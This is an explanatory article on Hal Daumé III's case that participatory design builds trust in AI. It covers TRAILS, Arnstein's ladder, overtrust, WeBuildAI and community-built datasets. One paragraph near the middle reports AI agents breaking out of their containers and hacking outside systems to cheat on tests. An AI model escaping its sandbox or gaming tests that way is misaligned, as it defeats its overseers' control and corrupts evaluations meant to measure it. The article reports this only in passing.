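# Hal Daumé III's argument for participatory design in trustworthy AI

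## Who is Hal Daumé III, and what is participatory design?

Hal Daumé III is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He directs the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which is funded by the US government and brings together researchers from four universities. Daumé argues that the people affected by an AI system should help conceive, build, evaluate and govern it, because people rarely trust what they have no say in. He draws on participatory design, a tradition that began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, in which the people who will live with a technology help to shape it. Researchers call participatory design applied to AI "participatory AI".

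### From language technology to its effects

Daumé studied mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California in 2006, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). He taught at the University of Utah, moved to Maryland in 2010, and added a post at Microsoft Research in New York in 2017. Most of his early papers are about methods, such as making a classifier trained on one kind of text work on another. From 2018 he also published papers on fairness and documentation, such as *Datasheets for Datasets*, written with six others. He continued to publish technical work, and his 2023 publications include both a reinforcement learning method and a sign language dataset that community members helped to make.

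In *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, an episode of the podcast AI or Not that Isom recorded at the TRAILS conference in February 2025, Daumé recalled starting out as "very strongly a technical AI person" who spent nearly all his time building new technology. He said his interests changed as recommender systems, and later chatbots, brought AI into people's daily lives. In an earlier interview, Roadmap's *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, he said that technologies he "had been building for fun started having impacts in the world".

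He still describes himself as "essentially an engineer". On the podcast he said that he is not a sociologist, lawyer or governance expert, and that he values TRAILS because it lets him work with people who are. That is an argument for involving other experts, whereas a paper he co-wrote five years earlier argues for involving everyone whose life a system affects, whether or not they use it.

Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Daumé and Hanna Wallach examined 146 papers on "bias" in language systems for *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). They searched the field's main archive for work on bias or fairness up to May 2020, then followed citations to find more. For each paper, they identified the harm that motivated it and the harm that its technique measured or reduced. They distinguished allocational harms, in which a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities such as credit or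 jobs, from representational harms, in which a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favorably or fails to recognize it.

The reasoning in this literature was thin. In 16% of the papers the motivation was vague or absent, and 32% showed no apparent moral concern, often treating bias as a problem because it hurt system performance. Thirty papers, or 21%, cited allocational harms as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or mitigate them.

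Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations. Researchers should ground their work in scholarship on language and social hierarchy. They should state which system behaviors are harmful, to whom and why. They should also start from the "lived experiences of members of communities affected" by the systems, and rethink the power relations between those communities and technologists. Blodgett and colleagues argued that the usual fairness fixes assume a system should exist and leave the decisions to its developers.

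Blodgett and colleagues use African-American English as their example. Software that screens for toxic language rates tweets with features of this variety as more offensive than tweets without them. Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to ask how this affects the speakers, not just treat it as an accuracy problem and collect more data. Schools and courts already penalize these speakers for how they talk, and they may now lose their posts or have to change how they write to keep them.

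The survey is good evidence that, as of 2020, researchers studying bias often could not say whom they were protecting or from what, though its percentages depend on how Daumé and his coauthors sorted the papers. It is weaker support for participation as a remedy, because it did not involve a participatory project and mentions participatory design in only half a sentence, in a list of traditions that researchers might draw on.

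### Participatory design and the ladder of participation

*Participatory AI* (2025) traces that tradition to 1970s Scandinavia, where mechanical automation threatened people's work and their dignity in doing it. Trade unions drove many of the first projects, sometimes with workplace researchers, to give workers power over the computer systems arriving in their workplaces. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a TRAILS review of 95 participatory AI projects, Magana Arango and Shilton explain that conventional system design missed workers' unwritten knowledge of their jobs. Designers and workers therefore built prototypes together and learned from each other.

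Participatory design had two justifications from the start. Workers had a democratic claim to a say in their own conditions, and they knew things that the designers did not. Either justification can hold without the other, so people may be owed a say even when it does not improve the product. The Scandinavian projects also had the advantage that a union could speak for a known workforce, whereas no such body represents the people affected by a social media feed.

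Discussions of how much say counts as participation usually refer to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an essay on American city planning. Arnstein drew on federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programs, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. She defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who had been shut out of politics and the economy, and ranked its forms on a ladder of eight rungs.

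| Rungs | Level | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials set out to "educate" or "cure" them |
| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | Information, a hearing, or a seat from which to advise; officials still decide |
| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | Room to negotiate, then a majority of the seats or full management |

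Consultation in the broad sense, where people give their views and others decide, covers the fourth and fifth rungs. Arnstein called consultation a sham when officials offer nothing else, because they give no assurance that they will take the views into account. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favors motherhood. The officials had already drafted a grant proposal.

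In her other example of consultation, the residents changed the plan. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The two sides agreed to drop the education program and set up credit institutions. So participation on a low rung can still change a decision. It did so here for the reason the Scandinavians had found, which is that the residents knew something the planners did not, but the residents had no guarantee that the planners would listen.

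Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and the real world might need 150 rungs. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including racism and paternalism among the powerful and the difficulty of organizing a representative group among the powerless. A further limitation is that the ladder measures power, while Daumé's claim is about trust.

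### Trust and trustworthiness

Research on trust in machines is older than the current wave of AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine.

This definition treats trust as an attitude, which Lee and See distinguish from the act of reliance. In their account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. By the same logic, people may rely on a system they distrust when an employer or a public agency leaves them no alternative.

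Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention in Lee and See's sequence. Daumé likewise describes trust as a willingness to hand something over at real risk to oneself. Both kinds of definition involve vulnerability and locate trust in the person who trusts.

Magana Arango and Shilton distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system. They describe trustworthy AI as AI that deserves the public's trust. A person's trust can be too high or too low for a given system. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short, which Daumé calls undertrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, Lee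 and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit of automation.

In the university's announcement of TRAILS, UMD Right Now's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Daumé warned that people who overtrust AI may give up their own power to systems that do not act in their interest, while people who undertrust it may avoid systems that could help them. More trust is therefore not good in itself, which complicates any claim that participation builds trust. Affected people might catch a fault that the designers then repair, which makes the system more trustworthy. But if they come away feeling heard while the system stays the same, any rise in their trust is a step towards overtrust.

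Katie Shilton, who leads the participatory design work at TRAILS, said in UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), "Ultimately, we can't control whether people trust AI or not." She added that developers can control whether the systems are trustworthy.

### TRAILS

Winning funding for the institute took three years, Daumé told the education site BestColleges (Castillo, 2023, *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness*). The National Science Foundation (NSF) rejected a first proposal from Maryland, and a year later Daumé thought another attempt would be too much work. In the third year he was still undecided when David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University, suggested a joint bid with Morgan State, a historically Black university in Maryland. The partners still needed a theme for the proposal, and they settled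 on participation in AI. The NSF then questioned them in what it calls a reverse site visit, which Daumé remembered as having "four hours to convince these people to give you 20 million".

The survey with Blodgett came out three years before the award, and its third recommendation already contains the core of the institute's theme. This suggests that the theme wasn't picked to please a funder. The bid seems to have turned one of the survey's recommendations into the institute's organizing principle.

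The NSF announced TRAILS on May 4, 2023, as one of seven new AI institutes sharing $140 million. TRAILS was to receive $20 million from June 2023 to May 2028, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, sharing the cost. By September 2025 the government had committed $17.2 million of it, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record. The launch announcement gave Cornell University a supporting role beside Maryland, George Washington and Morgan State. TRAILS now counts all four as primary institutions and budgets its federal money so that none of them gets more than half.

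The research has four parts, which the institute calls thrusts or "trails". Their leads have not changed since the launch:

- **Participatory design**, under Shilton, a professor of information at Maryland, brings the values and interests of affected people into the making of AI systems.
- **Methods and metrics**, under the Maryland computer scientist Tom Goldstein, develops algorithms and measures that reflect those values and help people understand how a system behaves.
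- **Sense-making**, under Broniatowski, studies how people interpret AI systems and when their level of trust is appropriate.
- **Participatory governance**, under Susan Ariel Aaronson, who researches international affairs at George Washington, asks how policymakers can encourage participation and accountability.

Virginia Byrne of Morgan State leads community projects on AI and education that span all four. The original plan, reproduced on the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* page, also included ethnographers who would study the institute itself and record how technical choices shape governance.

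By March 2026, more than 100 researchers were taking part, and those at George Washington came from all ten of its schools. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) reported these figures from the institute's second annual conference. In August, the institute awarded its fourth round of seed grants, just over $515,000 for five projects. The projects, listed in Ventsias (2026), show how wide the institute's remit has become. In one, students help design a course on AI in public health, which is participation in the strict sense. Another develops lightweight AI for safer drones and tests it in simulation.

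TRAILS has also changed how it describes the people it wants to involve. The 2023 announcement included a promise of input from "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". In November 2024, the strategy on its mission page, *Our Mission*, included "Centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI". By December 2025, the wording on the Maryland site's About page was "equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI".

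The two versions of the institute's research page differ in the same way. Participatory design served "diverse groups of people, particularly those that have been previously marginalized" on the older *Research* page, and serves "a broader range of stakeholders" and "all Americans" on the newer one. The newer page also omits the word "inclusiveness" from the entry on governance and describes Morgan State's expertise as working with "communities" rather than "diverse communities".

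In July 2026, George Washington University's Trustworthy AI home page still had the older mission text, although the TRAILS *About* page, which the university also hosts, had used the new wording since at least April. TRAILS gives no reason for the revision in any of these texts.

The central claim has softened as well. In the older mission text, the researchers wrote that AI systems can have neither trust nor accountability "without participation of diverse stakeholders", which makes participation a necessary condition. On the newer About page, TRAILS calls the public "unlikely to trust" a closed process and expects participatory research to increase trust over time. The newer claim is easier to defend, since a single widely trusted system built without help from outside the company would refute the older one.

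## What does Daumé mean by trust, and why does he say it needs participation?

Daumé gave his fullest account of trust in the Roadmap interview, published no later than February 2024. His account has three elements: the person who takes a risk, the technology, and the institutions that hold someone responsible when things go wrong.

### Trust as vulnerability

Daumé told Roadmap that he would have no need for trust if nothing could go wrong. When he follows Google Maps, for example, he trusts it not to drive him into a river. He also calls trust and risk "really personal". For instance, if two drivers get the same directions, the one who knows the roads will notice a bad turn that the one who is lost at night may miss. How far each should rely on the app therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

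His other example is an 18-wheeler passing him on the highway. He trusts that it won't change lanes and hit him, although he knows nothing about the driver. He knows that truckers need a license, that regulations cover how trucks are built, that there is insurance, and that the back of the truck has a number to call if something goes wrong. He concludes that trust also depends on "the social infrastructure that ensures some kind of accountability". Societies built that infrastructure gradually, adding stop lights, licenses and seatbelts, and he thinks it will be harder for it to keep up with AI.

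Licensing and construction rules make a crash less likely, while insurance and the phone number give people some recourse afterwards. None of them gives Daumé any information about this particular driver. Much of his trust on the highway is in institutions, so a purely technical test of an AI system would miss part of what makes it trustworthy. The nearest AI equivalent he has mentioned is outside auditing, which he listed among the questions for TRAILS when he spoke to Carroll for *Building AI You Can Trust* (2023).

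Opening the TRAILS conference in March 2026, Daumé also linked trust to whom a system serves. He said a five-year-old had defined "trusted" as "is there to help me", according to GW Today. He expected academics to quibble with this definition, but he took from it the idea that a system exists to benefit the people who use it or are affected by it. That includes people who never use it. For example, a navigation app may help drivers by sending them down a quiet street, at the expense of the people who live there.

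The child's definition also doesn't distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Daumé used it to explain what makes a system deserve trust, but people trust a con artist, who doesn't deserve it, because he seems to be there to help.

### Matching trust to the system

Technical quality matters to Daumé. He told Roadmap that he wants to know whether a system can communicate its uncertainty to people and show that it doesn't behave erratically. In 2023 he called it crucial that people base decisions about when to use AI on "a reasonable assessment of the risks", according to the University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The TRAILS launch announcement in UMD Right Now describes the aim as trust that matches a system's trustworthiness.

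An invented example shows the harm a mismatch can do. Suppose someone has 100 questions to answer, 80 routine and 20 unusual, and working alone gets 70% of each type right. An AI tool gets 90% of the routine questions right but only 40% of the unusual ones.

- A person who undertrusts the tool and ignores it gets 70 right.
- A person who overtrusts it and always follows it gets 80 right, made up of 72 routine questions and 8 unusual ones.
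- A person who follows it on the routine questions and works alone on the rest gets 86 right.

Overtrust is easy to miss here because a person who always follows the tool still does better than they would alone. To get 86 right, they need to know when the tool is likely to be wrong, so it helps if a system signals its uncertainty.

Daumé (2024) argued in a June talk, *Building Trustworthy AI Even When We Don't Understand It*, that trust is irrelevant when people can easily see that a language model's claims are untrue, but matters when they can't easily check. He had made the same point in an earlier talk, *Trust in the Absence of Verifiability* (Daumé, 2023). This fits his account of vulnerability, since a person who can check an answer in seconds risks little by asking for it.

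*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which Daumé co-wrote, reports an experiment on how people rely on AI when checking is hard. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims, half of which were true, came from a dataset whose contributors had written statements based on Wikipedia to fool other people.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system. A third group saw a short explanation from GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT, with a verdict of true or false. The fourth saw two explanations, one supporting the claim and one opposing it, and the fifth saw the passages and the single explanation. GPT-3.5 based its explanations on the same ten passages, and the verdicts in its single explanations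 were right 78% of the time.

On average, the explanations seemed to work well. People who read a single explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claims. They also took about 1 minute per claim, while the passage readers took 2.5. But the results differed greatly between the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly and those it had not.

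| What participants saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Participants often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. When they caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim that the American jurist Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx.

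Showing both sides reduced overtrust but made people less accurate when the single explanation was right, because they no longer had a single correct verdict to follow. Showing the passages with the explanation did not significantly improve on showing either alone, and people took 2.7 minutes per claim.

These percentages come from small groups judging deliberately difficult claims with a model that is now long out of date. People using a more accurate model would have fewer errors to miss, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would catch more of the errors that remained. The results support Daumé's concern about claims that people can't easily check, because a convincing explanation made participants rely on GPT-3.5 even when it was wrong. The experiment didn't test participation, since the participants had no say in the tool and the remedies that Si and colleagues tried only changed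 what appeared on the screen.

### The argument for participation

Daumé's reasons for participation are scattered across interviews. Put in order, they make an argument of five steps:

1. AI systems contain values and unstated norms. In May 2023 Daumé asked whether the values "baked into" these systems match those of the people they affect, according to Technical.ly's *With NSF Support, A Group of Tech and Policy Experts Team Up*. In the Roadmap interview, he gave the example of asking an image generator for a wintry scene with a fireplace. An unrequested cat is probably fine but an unrequested naked person probably isn't, and the user expects the tool to follow that norm without instructions.
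2. A small, homogeneous group now chooses them. In the same interview, he described OpenAI as a couple hundred "pretty demographically homogeneous people" whose decisions affect many others.
3. Affected people know things that the builders don't. In June 2023 he told the University of Maryland that understanding AI's risks requires engaging with the people it affects most. In February 2025 he said on AI or Not that developers who want to help someone have to understand that person's workflow. The general claim is an inference from these two statements.
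4. People rarely trust what they have no say in. Daumé said this almost word for word to Roadmap.
5. Affected people should therefore take part at every stage, from the first idea through building, evaluation and deployment to governance. He gave Castillo this list of stages in May 2023. The "therefore" is an inference, because he gave the reasons and the conclusion on different occasions.

Daumé's argument mixes the claim that participation makes AI systems better with the claim that it makes people trust them. His points about values, narrow teams and missing knowledge support only the first claim, because they would hold even if the public never learned that a company had consulted anyone.

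Daumé bases his claim about trust on the observation that people rarely trust what they have no say in. Even if that is true, having a say may not be enough to make them trust a system. They may take part, learn how the system works and decide to avoid it, which is a good result if the system is bad but doesn't increase trust.

Daumé's argument also has to cover people who didn't take part in the design, but as reconstructed here, it has no step that does so. A few dozen people might help design a chatbot that millions use. For their participation to gain the other users' trust, those users would have to hear about it and believe that the participants represented them and that the company had listened.

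In 2025 he put the claim about trust differently, saying in Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* that people won't trust AI if they don't "see what they care about reflected" in it. This version is more plausible, but it is a weaker argument for participation. A company could study people's concerns and build a system that reflects them without giving anyone a say. People could also have a say, lose the vote and find nothing they care about in the result.

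### The truck example as an objection

Daumé's truck example is a problem for the claim that people rarely trust what they have no say in. Ordinary drivers trust the trucks and truckers around them, though they have no part in designing the trucks or training the truckers. Most people who follow Google Maps had no part in designing it either.

The best reply is that drivers have a say through law and regulation. They elect the legislators who write traffic laws, and they can complain or sue when a trucking company breaks those laws. Daumé includes governance as one of the stages where people should participate, so he could count the truck as an example of participation that works.

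But if voting counts as having a say, people already have a say in every product that a democracy regulates, so the argument gives no reason to prefer design workshops to ordinary legislation. The reply also doesn't account for people who can't vote. A foreign tourist has seen thousands of trucks pass safely and will probably let the truck pass as calmly as a local driver does. Accountability and a good track record explain that trust better than having a say does.

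The example does support the narrower claim that direct participation matters most where institutions like those around trucking don't yet exist. In the Roadmap interview, Daumé saw such a gap in American AI policy. Congress had not passed even a data privacy law, which made him "extremely pessimistic" about an AI law. President Biden's executive order on AI surprised him, but he pointed out that it needed money from Congress. President Trump has since rescinded it. Where the law is missing, taking part in design could give people some of the influence that regulation would provide, although developers would have to agree to let them take part.

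### Augmentation and autonomous AI

Daumé prefers AI that augments people to AI that works autonomously, which gives him a reason to involve people that doesn't depend on trust. He told Roadmap that if he could change one thing, people would stop worrying about autonomous AI and think more about systems that help people. According to his own list of talks, he gave one titled "Forget Automation, Let's Augment" in 2024 and 2025.

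On AI or Not, Daumé said that helping workers is technically harder than replacing them. Developers can replace a worker by recording what the worker does and training a system to copy it, but to help the worker, they have to find out how that person works and what they want. In the Roadmap interview, he gave the example of a self-driving truck, which can drive but can't do the repairs that are also part of a trucker's job. He added that people like doing hard things, so automating the hardest part of a job may remove the part the worker enjoys.

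*Care, Wisdom, and Civics*, a 2026 paper Daumé co-wrote, applies this approach to volunteer moderators on Reddit. The researchers interviewed moderators of two communities, one for history questions and one for legal advice, and compared what they valued with what language models can do. According to Daumé's summary on his home page, models seemed well suited to helping with sensitive content and putting posts in context, but many aspects of community-building were beyond them. The researchers probably could not have learned from a log of deleted posts how much moderators cared about that work.

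He also imagines people being able to influence how a system behaves while they use it. In the Roadmap interview, he described a household robot that elderly people could teach in ways that come naturally to them, since each would want different things from it. They could do this without meeting its designers.

Augmentation is a better argument for involving users than for involving everyone a system affects. A tool might give a loan officer the help she wants while treating applicants unfairly, and the developers wouldn't discover the unfairness by studying her workflow.

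Daumé is interested in helping people now and is skeptical of AI as an existential risk. In the interview published by February 2024, he saw "zero evidence" that a rogue AI that kills people was even remotely close, and said the real concern was bad people using AI. That contrast looks weaker after 2026. That September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* described reports of AI agents that broke out of their containers and hacked outside systems to cheat on tests, and linked to OpenAI's account of an incident. These agents weren't trying to kill anyone, but the danger came from their own behavior, not from a criminal using them. Daumé had agreed with people worried about existential risk that today's AI systems are "pretty underconstrained".

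His more recent statements are broader. At a Washington Post summit in September 2025, he said the key question was how to make AI uplifting for everyone and that technology alone couldn't answer it, according to Maryland Today's *‘Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All,’ UMD Leaders Urge* (2025). In August 2026 he told Ventsias (2026) that TRAILS had moved the conversation beyond model accuracy to how AI performs in "human, institutional and societal contexts". His interest in institutions dates back to the truck example, but he doesn't repeat in either statement his claim that people rarely trust what they have no say in. Brief quotes in university news stories are weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

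## What happens when affected people take part, and does it build trust?

Participants in one well-documented project said they trusted the algorithm they had helped build. Other projects have produced better data or better measures of quality with help from the communities involved. There is much less evidence about whether participation caused the trust, or whether people who didn't take part would share it.

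### The stages of participation

Magana Arango and Shilton examined participants' tasks for links between participation and trust. They started with the steps Daumé's textbook *A Course in Machine Learning* gives for building an AI system and added newer ones for large language models, such as writing prompts. For each step, they worked out what participation could add to the participants' trust and to the system's trustworthiness.

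| Stage | What participants could learn (trust) | What developers could do better (trustworthiness) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Why developers want to automate this task | Pick a problem that suits the setting |
| Choosing data | Why developers use these data and indicators | Pick data that fit the setting |
| Collecting and labeling data | What the data include and leave out | Spot bias and unacceptable uses of data |
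| Choosing and training the model | What the model optimizes | Choose and tune a suitable model |
| Designing the interface | What the outputs do and don't represent | Show what people need to interpret the outputs |
| Auditing | How often the system goes wrong, and how | Find out which outputs are unacceptable |
| Deciding on adoption | The system's risks, performance and effects on the organization | – |

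The review gives examples for most stages. In Project Dorian, first responders labeled social media posts about a hurricane and then checked a classifier's accuracy in real time. In a sepsis project, clinicians judged whether a model recognized known cases, developers tuned it on their feedback, and nurses helped design the interface. Groups of Wikipedia editors work with engineers to fit automated moderation to their own standards and then audit the results. At the newest stage, Magana Arango and Shilton found little organized work on how communities write and choose prompts.

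The entries under trust are all kinds of knowledge, and knowledge can lower trust as well as raise it. Magana Arango and Shilton list no gain in trustworthiness at the adoption stage, although people who can reject a bad system may have more effect there than at any other stage.

The researchers searched Google Scholar, Google and YouTube for projects in the summer of 2023 and again a year later, covering material from 2017 to 2024. They included YouTube because many projects never publish an academic paper. They kept projects that involved people outside the core research team, and stopped searching when new finds no longer added a region, method or theoretical approach. The resulting 95 projects are therefore a better guide to the variety of participatory AI than to how common each kind is.

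North America and Europe accounted for 52% of the projects, while eight came from Asia, seven from Africa, six from Latin America and four from Oceania. The researchers used only English and Spanish search terms, so they probably missed projects elsewhere. Workshops and working groups were the most common method, at 14%, followed by interviews at 12%. Only 57 projects had methods described in enough detail for the researchers to match them to stages.

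In *Voices in the Loop*, a later atlas of 131 projects that builds on these 95, Mushkani (2026) counted 85 projects in which people helped formulate the problem, 72 in which they took part in governance and 57 in which they took part in evaluation. They took part in model training in only 16 projects and in model development in nine. He warns that these figures describe his collection and not the whole field, since he relied on public documents and searched mainly in English and German. If the pattern holds more widely, affected people mostly influence what a system is for and how others judge it, while engineers build the model.

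Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". They expect participation to help most by telling developers what people consider safe, functional and acceptable. They think building trust through participation alone would be expensive, because the trust participants gain may reach the wider public only indirectly. Their review identifies possible links by reasoning about what each task could teach people, and does not measure anyone's trust.

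### WeBuildAI

One project in the review did ask participants about trust. The nonprofit 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organizations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to match more than 100 donations with recipients by hand. They often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The staff wanted an algorithm to spread the food more evenly, but were unsure how to weigh a recipient's need against the distance a volunteer has to drive.

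In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked on this question for a year with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers explained that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them.

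Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since they last received a donation. The researchers had chosen the factors from those mentioned most in earlier interviews with people connected with the service.

A program then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. If *x* is the list of factor values for a possible match and *β* is the person's list of weights, the typical value of the match to that person is

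*μ*(*x*) = *β* · *x*,

which means multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. Because people don't always choose consistently, the model treats the value that someone sees on a given occasion as a random draw from a bell curve centered on *μ*(*x*). The program looks for the weights that best explain the person's choices. Someone who keeps choosing the poorer neighborhood despite a longer drive will end up with a heavy weight on poverty.

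Participants could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Fifteen of them later compared this rule with their learned model, without being told which was which, and saw how well each predicted their answers to 50 new questions. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One man chose his rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over the learned model, which matched 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

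For each donation, every model then ranks all the eligible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with a voting method called the Borda count. If there are *m* recipients, the one in position *k* in a ranking gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins.

Almost all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and the researchers used these shares. Because there were only three staff members, each one's model counted about five times as much as a volunteer's. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

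Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organization | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index of inequality (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

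The algorithm did better on every measure, but this doesn't show that participation was the reason. Dispatchers tended to pick organizations they had recently used, and any program that considered every eligible recipient would avoid that habit. Even picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, although, unlike the participants' algorithm, it did not favor poorer areas. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm whose weights experts had set on their own.

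All the participants interviewed said that the nonprofit's concern for fairness, openness to ideas and inclusion of several groups had raised their trust in both the algorithm and the organization. One volunteer, who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions, said he trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how his models were made and how they performed. A donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

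Another volunteer came to trust the nonprofit less. She saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her, and concluded that the staff's principles differed from hers. She also wondered whether the other participants had thought enough about their models. She still trusted the algorithm, but was glad that a human would make the final decision.

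These interviews show that participants can come to trust a system they helped build, and some of the reasons why, but they don't establish how much of that trust came from having a say. The participants had volunteered, eight of them left before the end, and no comparison group saw the same algorithm without helping to build it. The nonprofit had also not yet started using the algorithm, so participants were judging its recommendations rather than months of actual deliveries.

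### Participation in data and evaluation

Daumé has taken part in a project at the data stage. He and ten others co-wrote *ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023), which describes a collection of videos in American Sign Language (ASL). The videos are intended for a dictionary in which people look up a sign by making it in front of a webcam. Fifty-two signers, 49 Deaf and three hard of hearing, recorded 83,399 videos covering 2,731 signs. Deaf researchers worked on every part of the project, recruitment and consent materials put ASL first, and contributors received a $30 gift card for every 300 videos.

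When tested on signers who weren't in its training data, a model trained on these videos ranked the right sign first 63% of the time and in its top ten 91% of the time. The same type of model had scored 32% when other researchers trained and tested it on the largest earlier ASL dataset, which they had taken from the internet without the signers' consent. On 1,075 signs that appear in both datasets, the new model got 74% right and the older one 8%.

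Part of the gain comes from the new collection being about four times as large. When Desai and colleagues trained a model on only 20,077 of the videos, slightly fewer than the older dataset contains, accuracy fell to 48%. That is still above 32%, which suggests that quality mattered too. Asking fluent signers to record a named sign gives a reliable label, whereas labels for videos from the internet are often wrong. But the new model had an advantage in these tests, because its training and test videos came from the same recording platform.

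The signers recorded signs from an existing list, so it was mainly the Deaf researchers who could shape the project. Desai and colleagues argue that taking videos without consent erodes a community's trust, but they did not measure whether their own method increased it.

At the TRAILS conference in March 2026, Google researcher Michael Madaio described participation at the evaluation stage. According to GW Today, he and his colleagues held workshops in three South Asian countries to find better ways to judge AI-generated images than a single standard of accuracy, and arrived at five metrics. His account matches *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-wrote.

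The study had 37 participants, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. They wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented on the resulting images alone, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers distilled five criteria from what they said:

- **Incorrectness:** whether the image gets a physical object wrong, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** whether expected things are absent. One Sri Lankan never saw a beach, though the country is an island.
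- **Specificity:** whether details belong to the right group or region, such as the style of a sari.
- **Coherence:** whether the parts of the image fit together. An Indian participant objected to people boating at a Sikh temple.
- **Connotation:** what the image implies. A Pakistani participant complained that every man had a beard.

An outsider could check the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but would probably overlook the boats. This supports Daumé's point that affected people know things the builders don't. The workshops also showed that members of a community may disagree about what they want. Some Pakistani participants wanted more women in Western clothes, to counter the idea that their country is backward, while another thought the images should show how most women dress. Some participants could only say that an image had the wrong "vibe", which is hard to turn into a metric. Qadri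 and colleagues studied how people judge images, but did not test whether the five criteria lead to better images or more trust.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compares results with and without a community's input. The researchers worked with three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. At each organization, a leader consulted members and assembled 400 photographs showing how they wanted the world to see them. The leader then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. They used one overall score because the leaders had trouble separating how an image represented people from its technical quality.

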